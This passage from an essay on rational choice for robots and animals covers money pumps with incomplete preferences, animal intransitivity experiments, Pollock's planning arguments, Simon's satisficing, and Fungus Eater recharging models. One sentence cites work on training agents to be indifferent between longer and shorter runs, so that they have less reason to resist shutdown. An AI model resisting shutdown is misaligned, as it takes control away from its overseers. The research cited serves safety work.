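The rule would also save Helen from the cyclic pump, but it would make her choose against a preference. When the broker made his last offer, she would have to keep the city flat even though she prefers the village, because she had already turned down the coast, which she likes better than the village. If her preferences have a gap instead of a cycle, the rule never does this, provided that they are transitive. It only excludes some of the options that she doesn't rank against each other.

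Bradley (2015) similarly argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rational preferences need be neither complete nor transitive. They need only avoid cycles in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. Preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they contain no such cycles.

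The main objection to the rule is that it makes Helen's choices depend on her past. Suppose she gave up A-plus to live on the coast, and her neighbour Omar, who has the same preferences and savings, has always lived there. If the broker offers them both A, Omar may accept but Helen must refuse, although they face the same future. Gustafsson argues that only the options still available should matter. A-plus is gone, so its loss is a sunk cost, and if Helen doesn't prefer B to A, it is hard to see why taking A would be irrational.

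This objection is strong when an agent's preferences determine what it should do, since a past offer then gives it no reason to do otherwise. It is weaker when the agent has a gap. Helen's preferences leave both A and B open, so something else must decide. Choosing by what she gave up earlier is no more arbitrary than tossing a coin, and it keeps her from ending up worse off. But the rule requires a record of past offers, and a robot that lost its record would lose this protection.

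Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a more general rule for planning. Among the plans it currently finds acceptable, the agent follows one that none of the others beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent that reasons backwards with this rule, and whose preferences meet Bradley's condition, never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

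Critics worry that such an agent will gradually start to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. He also proves that the rule fills none of the gaps in the agent's preferences if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many gaps the rule can fill. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule just fills them all at the first step.

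We can assess this objection by imagining a hundred people with Helen's preferences. Some would stay in the city and some would move, and a £20 rent cut needn't change anyone's mind. If all hundred were indifferent between A and B, the rent cut would keep them all in the city. The first choice can therefore reveal a gap even if each person's later choices are predictable. Some researchers want machines to have such gaps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes agents trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes one reason to resist being shut down.

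Gaps in an agent's preferences cause a separate difficulty with gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains the lease on the city flat and which the lease on the coastal home. The left envelope also contains £20. However the coin lands, Helen has no preference between the two envelopes' contents, because £20 isn't enough to decide her choice between the city and the coast. Yet the left envelope gives her the same chance of each home as the right one, plus £20. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality requires her to prefer the left envelope. If they are right, an agent with such gaps can't assess a gamble just by comparing what it would get under each result of the toss.

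Money-pump arguments make a good case against any policy that predictably ends in a loss the agent could have avoided. They also count heavily against cyclic preferences, because an agent with such preferences can avoid the loss only by changing one or acting against one. But they don't show that an agent needs one scale for all its motives. The argument against leaving two goods unranked works only if past offers are irrelevant to the agent's choice, and an agent that remembers those offers can avoid the loss without ranking health against friendship. A single scale is still the simpler design, since it doesn't require the agent to remember past offers.

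### Choices by bees, jays and pigeons

Animals often choose differently when they face the same pair of options again, so biologists test for transitivity using the proportion of times an animal chooses each option. Suppose an animal chooses *a* over *b* more than half the time, and *b* over *c* more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that it also choose *a* over *c* more than half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that the proportion of times it chooses *a* over *c* be at least as large as the larger of the other two proportions.

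In *Modeling Natural Action Selection* (2005), edited by Bryson, Prescott and Seth, Alasdair Houston and colleagues discuss several such experiments. Shafir (1994) let honeybees choose between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much nectar they held. Waite (2001) offered grey jays tubes with different amounts of food at different distances from the entrance. Both studies found violations of weak and strong transitivity. Bateson (2002) and Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2002) found no violations.

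Navarick and Fantino (1972) tested pigeons with two white keys. Pecking at a key led, after about a minute on average, to a second stage in which that key changed colour and the other stopped working. Food followed after a further delay. The experimenters measured how the pigeon divided its pecks while both keys were white. It pecked about equally at a key that led to food after a fixed 7 seconds and one that led to food after a variable delay averaging 23 seconds.

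If each option had a fixed value for the pigeon, these two should have done equally well against any third option. They did so against a fixed delay of 15 seconds. But against a variable delay averaging 54 seconds, the shares of pecks they attracted differed by 0.12, well above the experimenters' threshold of 0.05. This violates strong transitivity, but it isn't the kind of cycle that makes a money pump possible.

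Houston and colleagues reproduce the general pattern with a model in which an option's value depends partly on the average time between rewards, and therefore on the delay attached to its rival. They give an example with three options:

| Option | Size of reward | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.03 | 30 seconds |
| *b* | 0.036 | 10 seconds |
| *c* | 0.643 | 90 seconds |

The model predicts that *a* will get 20 per cent of the pecks against either *b* or *c*, which suggests that *b* and *c* are equally attractive. But when *b* and *c* compete directly, *b* gets 60 per cent. The average time between rewards is 50 seconds when *a* competes with *b*, 90 seconds when *a* competes with *c*, and 80 seconds when *b* competes with *c*. The long delay for *c* makes the wait for *b* seem relatively short.

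The pigeons were working only for food, so inconsistent choices don't require conflicting motives. They also don't show that an animal lacks a common scale, since the model gives each option a single number in each context. An earlier model by Houston attributes the general form of the bees' and jays' choices to limits on how accurately they can make decisions.

An animal can also seem inconsistent because its needs have changed. Suppose a jay can take one raisin in the open, two from a short tube or three from a long tube, and is more vulnerable to predators the further it goes into a tube. When the jay is well fed, it has a better chance of survival if it takes one raisin rather than two, and two rather than three. When it is close to starving, it needs three raisins to survive the night, so it takes three rather than one. An experimenter who combined these choices would see a cycle, even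 though the jay had a complete and transitive ranking each time and chose what gave it the best chance of survival.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues (2004) showed that unintended differences in energy reserves can explain some apparently irrational choices, in which adding a new option made animals choose an existing one more often. Houston and colleagues don't think this explains the intransitive choices of the bees, jays and pigeons. Experimenters can check by measuring each animal's reserves before it chooses and comparing only choices made in the same state.

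## A planetary rover whose plans can always be extended

Unlike Helen, who had only two homes to choose between, a rover exploring an unfamiliar planet can keep inventing plans and can lengthen any plan by adding another step. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that for such an agent "the best plan" usually has no definite meaning, even if the agent can put a number on every outcome.

Pollock, a philosopher who also built reasoning programs, begins with the rule that an agent should choose the single action with the highest expected value. In his example, a delivery robot with a package and a low battery must decide whether to deliver or recharge first, and which recharging station to use. The cheaper station is across town, where other jobs would keep the robot busy all afternoon. The table gives invented values for the four combinations.

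| Station | Recharge, then deliver | Deliver, then recharge |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby and expensive | 8 | 5 |
| Across town and cheap | 4 | 7 |

The robot should recharge first if it uses the nearby station, but deliver first if it uses the one across town, because otherwise the package will be very late. Delivering first is therefore worth either 5 or 7, depending on which station the robot later chooses, so it may have no expected value on its own.

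Actions can also be worth more together. Pollock imagines an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Suppose each load is worth 10, and carrying both at once risks damaging the springs, with an expected loss of 4. A single trip with both loads is worth 16, more than a trip with either load alone. But two separate trips are worth 20, less a little fuel. An agent that compares single trips will overload the truck, so Pollock concludes that agents should choose between plans instead of single actions.

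### A better rival for every plan

He then says that two plans compete if carrying out both is worth less than carrying out one of them alone. For example, suppose an office robot has to copy a document and take it to either of two offices. Visiting both would take more effort and achieve nothing extra, so the two plans compete. The obvious rule is to adopt a plan only if no competitor has a higher expected value.

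Suppose that delivering to office 1 is worth 10, delivering to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the robot's battery, an unrelated errand, is worth 5. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 13. This longer plan still competes with delivering to office 1, and is worth more. But delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, which is better still. Adding another errand worth 4 to the office 2 plan would raise its value to 17. As long as the robot can think of another worthwhile errand, every plan has a better competitor, so under the rule, the robot should adopt none of them.

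One could object that a delivery and an unrelated errand don't form a genuine plan. Pollock replies that the two trips with gold and silver also combine separate jobs, and the agent ought to choose that combination.

Comparing the plans fairly, with the errand added to both or to neither, works better. Office 1 leads by 10 to 8 without the errand and by 15 to 13 with it, so the robot has a good reason to go to office 1 either way. The reversal argument doesn't remove that reason, but it does show that the robot can't test a short plan by checking it against every longer one. Office 1 can still lose its lead. If the charger were next to office 2, recharging might add 8 to that plan and only 5 to the other, and office 2 would win by 16 to 15. The robot therefore can't be sure which delivery is better until it knows what else it will do.

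### A policy for the rover's whole life

The standard reply is to compare complete policies, which prescribe an action for every situation the agent could meet in its lifetime. Nobody can add an errand to a complete policy, because it already covers all the agent's time.

A well-known theorem guarantees that a best policy exists for any finite Markov decision process with bounded, discounted reward. Such a process has finitely many states and actions, the reward at each step stays within fixed limits, and the discount factor is below 1. If no step is worth more than 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the total can't exceed 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which is 100, so every policy has a finite value. With four states and three actions, there are only 81 ways to assign one action to each state. According to the theorem, at least one of these 81 policies does as well as any other policy could, whatever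 state the agent starts in.

Pollock accepts that complete policies would escape his reversal argument, but he says no real agent could construct one. An agent that notices only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings can distinguish 2<sup>300</sup> situations, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. He cites an estimate of 10<sup>78</sup> for the number of elementary particles in the universe. A well-behaved world might let the agent treat many situations alike, but he doubts this would help enough.

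He adds a puzzle to show how quickly the numbers grow. A table holds 300 numbered blocks, and each has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each removed block earns $100 and each push costs $2. Half the blocks, on average, are greasy. The arm always lifts a clean block but lifts a greasy one only one time in ten. The player has 300 turns to push a button and can pay $1 between turns to see which blocks remain.

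The best plan is to push each button once and never look. A first push succeeds 55 per cent of the time, so it earns $53 on average after its cost. A second push earns only $8 on average, because a block that remains after the first must be greasy, and the player has just enough turns to try every block once. Pollock reports that everyone he asked found this plan quickly. Yet a complete policy would have to cover more than 10<sup>744</sup> states of knowledge, and none of the planning programs he had surveyed could solve the puzzle.

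The puzzle is good evidence that a planner should ignore most situations it will never reach. But the puzzle has a definite best plan, so it can't support the stronger claim that the optimum is undefined. The particle comparison can't support that claim either, because a number can exist even if no computer could find it.

Pollock also answers that a rover's goals change. When the rover detects an approaching sandstorm, it should adopt the goal of finding shelter. Its designer can't replace this with a permanent goal of never being caught in a storm, because one failure would make that goal unattainable and leave the rover no reason to avoid the next storm. A defender of complete policies can reply that the designer should instead penalize every hour the rover spends in a storm. Under that policy, the rover would seek shelter whenever a storm approached, so its goal would change while the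 standard for a good outcome stayed the same.

This reply works only if the designer can list the possible situations and value them in advance. Simon remarks in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that an organism doesn't know how much it likes cheese until it has eaten some. If a rover finds something its designers never considered, they may have to decide for the first time how much it matters. Until they do, the theorem doesn't apply, because nobody has specified the process whose reward the policy should maximise. Pollock's argument therefore shows that the optimum is undefined when the list of plans or the values are left open. When both are fixed and finite, it shows only that the rover can't find the optimum.

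### A wine that improves for ever

In a 1983 paper, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), Pollock described a choice with no best option. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. The problem is to decide when its owner should drink it.

Suppose the owner will live for ever and doesn't mind waiting, and the wine's quality after *n* years is 10 − 10/*n*. It scores 9 after ten years, 9.5 after twenty and 9.9 after a hundred. The wine would always be better a year later, but if she always waits, she never drinks it. More computing power wouldn't help, because there is no best date to find. The theorem about policies doesn't apply, since the bottle can reach infinitely many ages and she doesn't discount the future.

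Discounting can restore a best date. If the wine's quality equals its age in years and the owner's discount factor is 0.9, drinking it after *n* years is worth *n* × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is highest at nine and ten years, a tie. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best dates are nineteen and twenty years. The best date depends heavily on how impatient she is, and discounting doesn't always produce one. If the quality doubled every year, the discounted value would still grow by 80 per cent a year at a discount factor of 0.9.

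A rover will eventually wear out, so it can't wait forever. If it also has finitely many distinct actions and observations, some plan must be at least as good as all the others. But the rover still needs a way to act before it has found that plan.

### Improving a plan piece by piece

Pollock's alternative is locally global planning. The agent builds small plans for particular goals but judges each one by its effect on a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted and not yet carried out. The procedure has five steps:

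1. Start with an empty master plan.
2. Propose a change, usually by taking a goal and working backwards to conditions that already hold.
3. Estimate the master plan's expected value with and without the change. The difference is the change's marginal expected value.
4. Make the change if this difference is positive.
5. Return to step 2, and follow the current master plan whenever it is time to act.

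Suppose a rover plans to drill in a crater. Success is worth 20 and the battery has a 0.9 probability of lasting, so the master plan is worth 18. The rover then considers photographing a ridge on the way, which is worth 6 but lowers the probability of successful drilling to 0.5. The new total would be 16, so the marginal expected value is −2 and the rover rejects the change. If it takes the photograph on the way back instead, poorer light reduces the photograph's value to 5, but the probability of successful drilling stays at 0.9. The total rises to 23, so the rover adopts this plan.

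A change to a plan may also remove part of it. When a robot truck finds a cheaper filling station, it has to delete its old refuelling plan as it adds the new one, because it can fill its tank only once. The agent can also plan for goals it doesn't have yet, by multiplying the value each goal would have by the chance that it will arise. This may justify filling the tank before fuel runs low.

This is manageable if plans for valuable goals are usually worthwhile, if the value of several plans together is usually the sum of their separate values, and if the agent can detect and repair most of the exceptions. Pollock gives reasons to expect all this. However, he had not built a working program, and he calls his suggestions for one speculative. Thirty plans with ten steps each would give a master plan of 300 instructions, which is tiny compared with a complete policy.

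But the procedure can get stuck. An agent that plans to carry the gold and silver together gains nothing by switching to a trip with the gold alone. To do better, it has to delete the old plan and add both separate trips at once. Pollock allows such combined changes, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly and he doesn't say which to try first. His procedure also requires one expected value for the whole master plan, so Helen could not use it to decide whether moving to the coast would improve her life.

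### Taking the first option that is good enough

Simon proposed that an agent should satisfice, which doesn't require a common scale. In his 1955 paper, a person selling a house considers any price of at least $15,000 satisfactory and accepts the first offer that high. Psychologists call this threshold an aspiration level. When an option has several kinds of value, each kind can have its own level, much as Simon's gentleman at dinner had several criteria for his meal.

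A rover could choose a place to drill in the same way. It might require a slope of less than 15 degrees, at least four hours of sunlight a day and a type of rock it hasn't sampled, and stop at the first site that meets all three conditions. Simon suggests that the aspiration level should rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. The rover might require six hours of sunlight if the first three sites all qualified, or accept three hours if ten sites in a row failed. These adjustments tend to leave at least one satisfactory option, but not too many. An agent can also keep its standards and look at more options, which Simon regards as a mark of persistence.

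Simon again gives no rule for which standard to lower first, and the order matters when one of the standards protects a need. If the battery requires three hours of sunlight a day, the rover should accept a familiar rock before it accepts only two hours of sunlight.

Satisficing can save a lot of computation. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. When he looked for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions.

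The word "satisficing" comes from Simon's 1956 paper, which turned from the agent's limits to its environment. Simon later said, in a summary quoted in Collins's *Simon's Models of My Life*, that the paper showed how simple choice mechanisms could keep an organism alive when it had several incommensurable needs. Suppose, for example, that a rover has a one-in-ten chance of finding a sunny spot each time it moves. If its battery lasts for 50 moves, the chance that it finds none is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 200. If the battery lasts for 100 moves, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. A larger battery can therefore make up for a crude search, and the rover never has to compare all the sunny spots.

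An agent that knows its prospects can calculate when to stop. Suppose a seller has three days, and each day brings one offer of $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, all equally likely. On the last day she must take whatever she is offered, which is $15,000 on average. On the second day she should therefore accept only $16,000 or $18,000, so at the start of that day she can expect $16,000 on average. On the first day she should reject anything below $16,000. In an appendix, Simon derives the general rule that the lowest acceptable price equals what the seller can expect if she waits. But she needs almost complete information about future offers to apply it. Without that information, she can start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust.

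The same reasoning applies to time spent computing. Suppose a rover's planner finds a 60-minute route after one minute of computing, a 50-minute route after two, a 47-minute route after three and a 46.5-minute route after four. The rover arrives soonest if it stops computing after three minutes, but it can determine this in advance only by predicting how much each further minute would improve the route. An anytime algorithm at least gives it a usable route if a storm forces it to leave early.

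Pollock distinguishes his procedure from satisficing. A satisficer rejects plans that fall below its standard and stays content with the first one that meets it. Pollock's agent provisionally accepts any plan that is better than nothing and replaces it when it finds a better one.

### Where the standard comes from

The owner of the EverBetter Wine could decide to drink it when it scores 9, which would take ten years, or she could hold out for 9.5. Nothing about the wine determines which standard she should use. Critics of satisficing argue that a standard is either arbitrary or the result of optimising. *We Are Optimizers* regards the case for satisficing as very weak when all the options are available. A seller with offers of $16,000 and $25,000 has no reason to take the lower one. The paper finds satisficing more plausible when the agent has to use resources to search for options. Even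 then, a critic can say that a person who stops searching is optimising, taking those resources into account.

Simon answers that an agent usually doesn't know how much effort further search would take or what it would find, and has no weights for comparing different kinds of payoff. This is a convincing description of most searches. The critic's claim also fails for the wine, since there is no optimum for the owner's standard to approximate.

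A related worry is that choosing a standard, or aspiration level, may take a lot of deliberation, as Olson (2025) notes in *Constructivist Robots Assembling Value-Based Decision Heuristics*. He also describes a regress, in which an agent has to choose the best way to decide, then the best way to choose that, and so on. Following earlier psychologists, he answers that the agent can stop the regress by using a method of choosing that is good enough. Optimisers face the same regress, because working out how long to calculate also takes calculation. As a proof of concept, Olson simulated a household robot that used three strategies, assembled from a set of simple components, to look for a book.

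Some standards come from needs. A rover's heaters and battery determine how much charge it needs to survive a cold night, but no similar fact determines how good a photograph should be. Simon also grants that judging which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader criterion that covers both.

### Robots in fog

In *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested such procedures on a treasure hunt. A person or robot had to explore an unfamiliar space, find objects and use features such as colour and shape to decide which were treasures. The researchers recorded six people doing this in virtual reality and turned their habits into rules for robots.

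When the only difficulty was a limited budget for observing features, two optimising planners beat the human participants on all four measures, including accuracy and distance travelled. The planners calculated a route and the number of features to observe, and they could take the budget into account because it was easy to describe mathematically.

Simulated fog, which cut the robot's view to about a metre in a space 20 metres square, reversed the result. The optimising planners had trouble moving and classifying objects because they had little information about the layout. A rule called AdaptiveSwitch, based on the human searches, did much better. It sends the robot straight to any object it detects. Otherwise the robot follows a wall, sweeps an area or moves at random, and becomes less likely to repeat a method that has gone on too long without success. The table compares this rule with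 two of its component methods in one simulated workspace.

| Objects present | AdaptiveSwitch | Random walk only | Area sweep only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 classified, 86 m | 7 classified, 165 m | 3 classified, 224 m |
| 13 | 13 classified, 149 m | 11 classified, 292 m | 6 classified, 246 m |
| 15 | 15 classified, 160 m | 11 classified, 237 m | 8 classified, 206 m |

The researchers also tested a small wheeled robot in a fog-filled plastic box about three metres long. They compared AdaptiveSwitch with a simpler rule that mostly drives forward and occasionally turns, running each rule five times in each of three layouts. The robot found every object with both rules. In the first layout, it travelled 6.43 metres on average with AdaptiveSwitch, 23 per cent less than the 8.38 metres it travelled with the simpler rule. Chen and colleagues did not report runs of the optimising planners in real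 fog, so the physical trials show only that one simple rule was more efficient than another.

They tested time pressure separately by having a computer classify cars as acceptable or not from up to six features. With three-quarters of the full time available, three rules that dropped the less informative features were more accurate than a program that used all six. Chen and colleagues call this program "Bayes optimal", but it was a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes the features are independent within each class. If that assumption is wrong, using every feature may not give the best answer.

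The fog results are good evidence that a robot can search well without a model of its surroundings. They are weaker evidence for Simon's particular proposal, because AdaptiveSwitch changes how the robot searches but has no aspiration level that rises or falls. The robot still tries to classify every object before time runs out. The results also don't show that every optimising planner would fail in fog, since one designed to plan its own exploration might do better than the two tested.

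## A mining robot that must choose between working and refuelling

Even a robot with only two things to do can face a hard choice between them. In 1961 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda described the Fungus Eater, a robot that mines uranium ore on a distant planet, Taros, and gets its energy by eating wild fungi. His paper first appeared in Hokkaido University's *Hokkaido Report of Psychology*. Toda wanted psychologists to study how a complete agent organises its behaviour over time, instead of testing one faculty at a time in the laboratory. Roboticists also took up the idea, and Pfeifer (1994) named his experimental robots "New Fungus Eaters".

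The Fungus Eater collects no ore on any step it spends getting food, but if it runs out of fungus, it stops for good. In *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, Toda and Miyamae (1967) stress that survival is not one of the robot's goals. It pursues only ore for its own sake, and eats because it needs energy to collect more.

Toda and Miyamae reduce the robot's life to a walk along a forking path. At some forks, a fungus lies on one branch and a lump of ore on the other, and the robot can take only one of them. Let *p* be the chance of finding such a pair at each fork, and let each fungus provide enough energy for *a* steps. One fungus then gives the robot *p* × *a* further chances of ore on average. If *p* × *a* is less than one, the robot should always take the ore. If it is more than one and the robot never wears out, the robot should always take the fungus, so it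 never mines anything. In theory, Toda and Miyamae have it collect an infinite amount of fungus first and an infinite amount of ore afterwards. The owner of the EverBetter Wine faced a similar problem, because waiting another year was always better.

Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, points to two flaws in Toda's description. The robot can store any amount of fungus, and a kilogram of ore tomorrow counts for as much as a kilogram today, so it loses nothing by putting off work. Limiting the store doesn't remove the second flaw. According to Toda and Miyamae, an immortal robot with a limited stomach should simply try to keep it full all the time when *p* × *a* is more than one.

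### Multiplying deficits by cues

In the 1990s the ethologist David McFarland and his colleague Emmet Spier studied the work-refuel cycle, in which a robot works, finds fuel, refuels and starts again. Each cycle may leave the robot's owner a little richer, but if it also leaves the battery a little emptier than the cycle before, the robot can't keep going.

Researchers have studied the two-resource problem, in which an agent has two needs, each met by a different resource, and can pursue only one at a time. For a mining robot, the two resources might be energy and the ore its owner expects. Wawerla doubts that having two resources is what makes the choice hard. A robot that collects fungi both for its owner and for itself deals with only one resource, but still has to decide when to leave a patch that is running low.

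Under McFarland and Spier's cue-deficit rule, the agent scores each need by multiplying its deficit (how far the need is from being met) by a cue (how available the resource appears to be). It then serves the need with the higher score. For example, a robot might have an energy deficit of 6 and an ore deficit of 4. If the charger's light is faint, with a cue of 0.5, charging scores 3.0. If the ore is close by, with a cue of 0.9, mining scores 3.6, so the robot mines even though its energy deficit is larger.

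The rule follows from McFarland and Richard Sibly's earlier assumption that the cost of a deficit grows with its square, so a deficit of 6 costs 36 and a deficit of 4 costs 16. Reducing the first deficit by a small amount then lowers the cost by 12 times that amount, and reducing the second lowers it by 8 times that amount. If the cues measure how quickly the robot can reduce each deficit, charging lowers the cost by 12 × 0.5 = 6 per step and mining by 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, so the robot should mine. Wawerla remarks that they chose the square purely for mathematical reasons. If the cost grew with the cube of the deficit instead, charging would lower it by 54 and mining by only 43.2, so the robot should charge.

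The rule works badly when the scores are close and switching takes time. Suppose each step of mining or charging lowers the corresponding deficit by 1, a deficit grows by 0.25 in every step the robot doesn't spend reducing it, and the trip between the mine and the charger takes two steps. The cues stay constant, and the robot starts at the mine.

| Step | What the robot has just done | Energy deficit | Ore deficit | Energy score | Ore score |
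|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 6 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 | Mined for one step | 6.25 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Travelled to the charger | 6.75 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | Charged for one step | 5.75 | 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 6 | Travelled to the mine | 6.25 | 4.25 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The robot has spent four of its six steps travelling, and both deficits have grown. By the time it reaches the charger on its fourth trip, mining scores higher, so it turns back without charging. If it had mined for three steps and then charged for three, both deficits would have been 1.25 lower when it returned to the mine than at the start.

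A real robot might dither less, because the charger's light gets brighter as the robot approaches. A designer could also make the robot switch only when the other task's score leads by some margin, but the right margin depends on the length of the trip, which the rule doesn't include.

Cues cause another problem when the robot can't detect a charger. The energy cue is then zero, and so is the score for refuelling, however empty the battery is. Spier's remedy was an "ambient" cue, a small minimum value that represents the chance that there is a charger out of sight.

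Spier and McFarland compared the cue-deficit rule with four alternatives in simulation, varying how far the agent could see and how the resources were distributed. They reported that it did very well in every setting and lost only when the resources weren't clustered and the agent had a short range of vision. The rule that beat it chose the resource with the lowest calculated cost, or the nearest resource if the chosen one was out of sight. From their graphs, Wawerla thinks this alternative did about as well as the cue-deficit rule overall, and that simply taking the nearest resource did remarkably well for such a crude method.

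### How long to charge

The cue-deficit rule doesn't look ahead, so it also has trouble with work that loses value if done late. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) model this case in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*. A robot travels between a charger and a work site. It earns one unit for each second of work, discounted by a factor β for every second that has passed since the start.

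If the first spell of work begins after *s* seconds and lasts *w* seconds, it earns

*R* = β<sup>*s*</sup> × (β<sup>*w*</sup> − 1) / ln β,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a full cycle of charging, working and travelling takes *T* seconds, each spell earns β<sup>*T*</sup> times as much as the one before. A robot that keeps going forever therefore earns *R* / (1 − β<sup>*T*</sup>) in total.

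The robot has to decide when to stop working. If it leaves with more charge than it needs for the trip back, it postpones work it could have done now, and if it leaves with too little, it gets stranded on the way. The two sensible policies are therefore to work until it has just enough charge to get back, or to use up everything at the work site and never move again. Using up everything is better if the extra work is worth at least as much as all the later spells, which are worth *R* × β<sup>*T*</sup> / (1 − β<sup>*T*</sup>). Wawerla and Vaughan suggest that using up everything may be right for a rescue mission, where the energy for the trip home could do more good at the site.

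The model was tested on a simulated office robot that takes about 85 seconds to travel each way. The robot draws 2 amps while driving and 4 while working, and charges at 2 amps. The model predicts that the robot should let its battery run out if the discount factor β is below 0.9979 per second, and the simulation closely agreed. At 0.9979, work loses half its value for every five and a half minutes it is delayed.

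The robot must also decide when to stop charging. At a discount factor of 0.9997, the model's best charging time is 1,219 seconds per cycle, while 1,170 seconds did best in the simulation. The robot needs 5,040 seconds to charge fully from empty, so it should leave with its battery about a quarter full. Wawerla and Vaughan note that roboticists had generally assumed a robot should charge fully whenever it stops. If the robot won't return to work after a single job, it should charge for longer, about 2,873 seconds.

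Whether a full charge is wasteful depends on how the owner values time. The table applies the model to a robot that repeats its cycle forever, starting with an empty battery.

| Charging time per cycle | Share of time spent working | Discounted earnings, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1,219 seconds | 27% | 100% |
| 2,873 seconds | 31% | 83% |
| 5,040 seconds (full) | 32% | 55% |

Charging fully lets the robot make fewer trips, so it spends more of its time working. But it also delays the first work by more than an hour, and by then each second of work is worth much less to an owner who discounts at 0.9997. That owner should choose the shortest charge in the table, while an owner who wants the most work per day should choose the full charge, even though both know the same facts about the robot.

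### Ten units now or twenty in five steps

The same disagreement arises in a simpler choice. Suppose the Fungus Eater has reached a deposit of 10 units of ore, and a richer deposit of 20 units is five steps further on. The robot has enough energy to mine only one of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the richer deposit is worth 20 × 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 11.8, so the robot should go on, but with a factor of 0.85 it is worth only about 8.9, so the robot should stop. The richer deposit is the better choice only if the discount factor exceeds about 0.87.

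Discounting by a fixed factor per step is called exponential discounting, and it keeps an agent's choices consistent over time. If the robot is still ten steps from the nearer deposit, those steps shrink both deposits' values by the same proportion, so its preference will be the same when it reaches the nearer one.

People and animals often seem to discount hyperbolically instead. In a simple version, a reward's value is its amount divided by one plus the delay. From ten steps before the nearer deposit, the 10 units are worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the 20 units are worth 20/16, or 1.25, so the robot sets out for the richer deposit. When it reaches the nearer one, the 10 units are worth 10 and the 20 units are worth 20/6, or 3.3, so it stops there. The preference reverses when the nearer deposit is four steps away. The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that a person who doesn't discount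 exponentially will generally want to abandon her plans in this way.

Ainslie (2021), in *Elster's Eclecticism in Analyzing Emotion*, writes that experiments have often shown people discounting delayed rewards hyperbolically, though researchers still dispute the curve's exact shape. He describes an addictive reward as one that people repeatedly choose when it is close but want less than the alternatives when they consider it from a distance.

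But a reversal isn't always a mistake. Wawerla cites the biologist Alex Kacelnik's point that hyperbolic discounting is equivalent to maximising the rate of reward. If an animal faces the same choice repeatedly and each round takes one step plus the delay, the amount divided by one plus the delay is its reward per step. Taking 10 units at once brings in 10 per step, while waiting five steps for 20 brings in only 3.3. If both options take ten steps longer in every round, waiting for the 20 brings in more per step. An animal that evolved to make repeated choices could therefore do well with a rule that works badly for a one-time choice. The Fungus Eater on its way to the richer deposit faces a single choice. If it reverses its preference, it gives up that deposit without having learned anything new.

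### Averages, survival and a known last day

A designer could avoid discounting by having the robot maximise its average reward per step. Wawerla tested a method of this kind on a simulated robot that had to visit a series of sites as quickly as possible. It could recharge fully at a station or slowly, anywhere, from solar cells. Using this method, the robot looks ahead over the sites it can reach on its remaining charge and goes to the station when the detour gains the most energy per second. In one example with five sites, it took 4,544 seconds, while the best possible route took 4,446. A robot that recharged whenever its battery fell below a fixed level took 6,955 seconds, and one that adjusted this level to its distance from the station took 5,742.

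Over series of 1,000 sites, the method did 14 per cent better on average than the adjustable level and 55 per cent better than the fixed one. Nobody could compare it with the best route for series that long, because the number of possible plans doubles with each extra site. These are good results for a task with no deadline, in which an hour saved at the end counts as much as an hour saved at the start.

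Averages are a poor guide over an unlimited future. A robot that refuels for a thousand years and then mines steadily has the same long-run average as one that starts mining today. If the robot is certain to break down eventually, the average over all future time is zero whatever it does. The designer can instead take the average over the robot's working life, but then she must know or estimate how long that will be.

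The robot can't earn anything once it runs out of energy, but if it may never risk running out, it should stay beside the charger. The designer therefore has to specify how much risk is acceptable or how much work the robot must do. According to Wawerla, Pfeifer did the latter by making the Fungus Eater face unemployment if it collected ore too slowly.

The problem is easier if the robot knows which step will be its last. *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4* (Nakahara and Toda, 1964) analyses a game with a fixed number of steps, in which fungi and ore turn up independently of each other. If the robot has 20 steps left and enough energy for 11, and each fungus provides energy for three, it needs three more fungi. Once it has enough energy to reach the last step, it should take only ore.

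Until then, the robot's best choice depends on how much fungus it has and how much more it needs. For example, suppose it needs one more fungus, and at each fork it has a 0.4 chance of finding a fungus and a 0.5 chance of finding ore. It now sees both. If it has energy for two steps, it will collect an average of 2 units of ore by taking the fungus and 1.9 by taking the ore, so it should take the fungus. If it has energy for three steps, the averages are 2.5 and 2.64, so it should take the ore. It then has two more chances to find a fungus, and may find one at a fork where there is no ore to give up.

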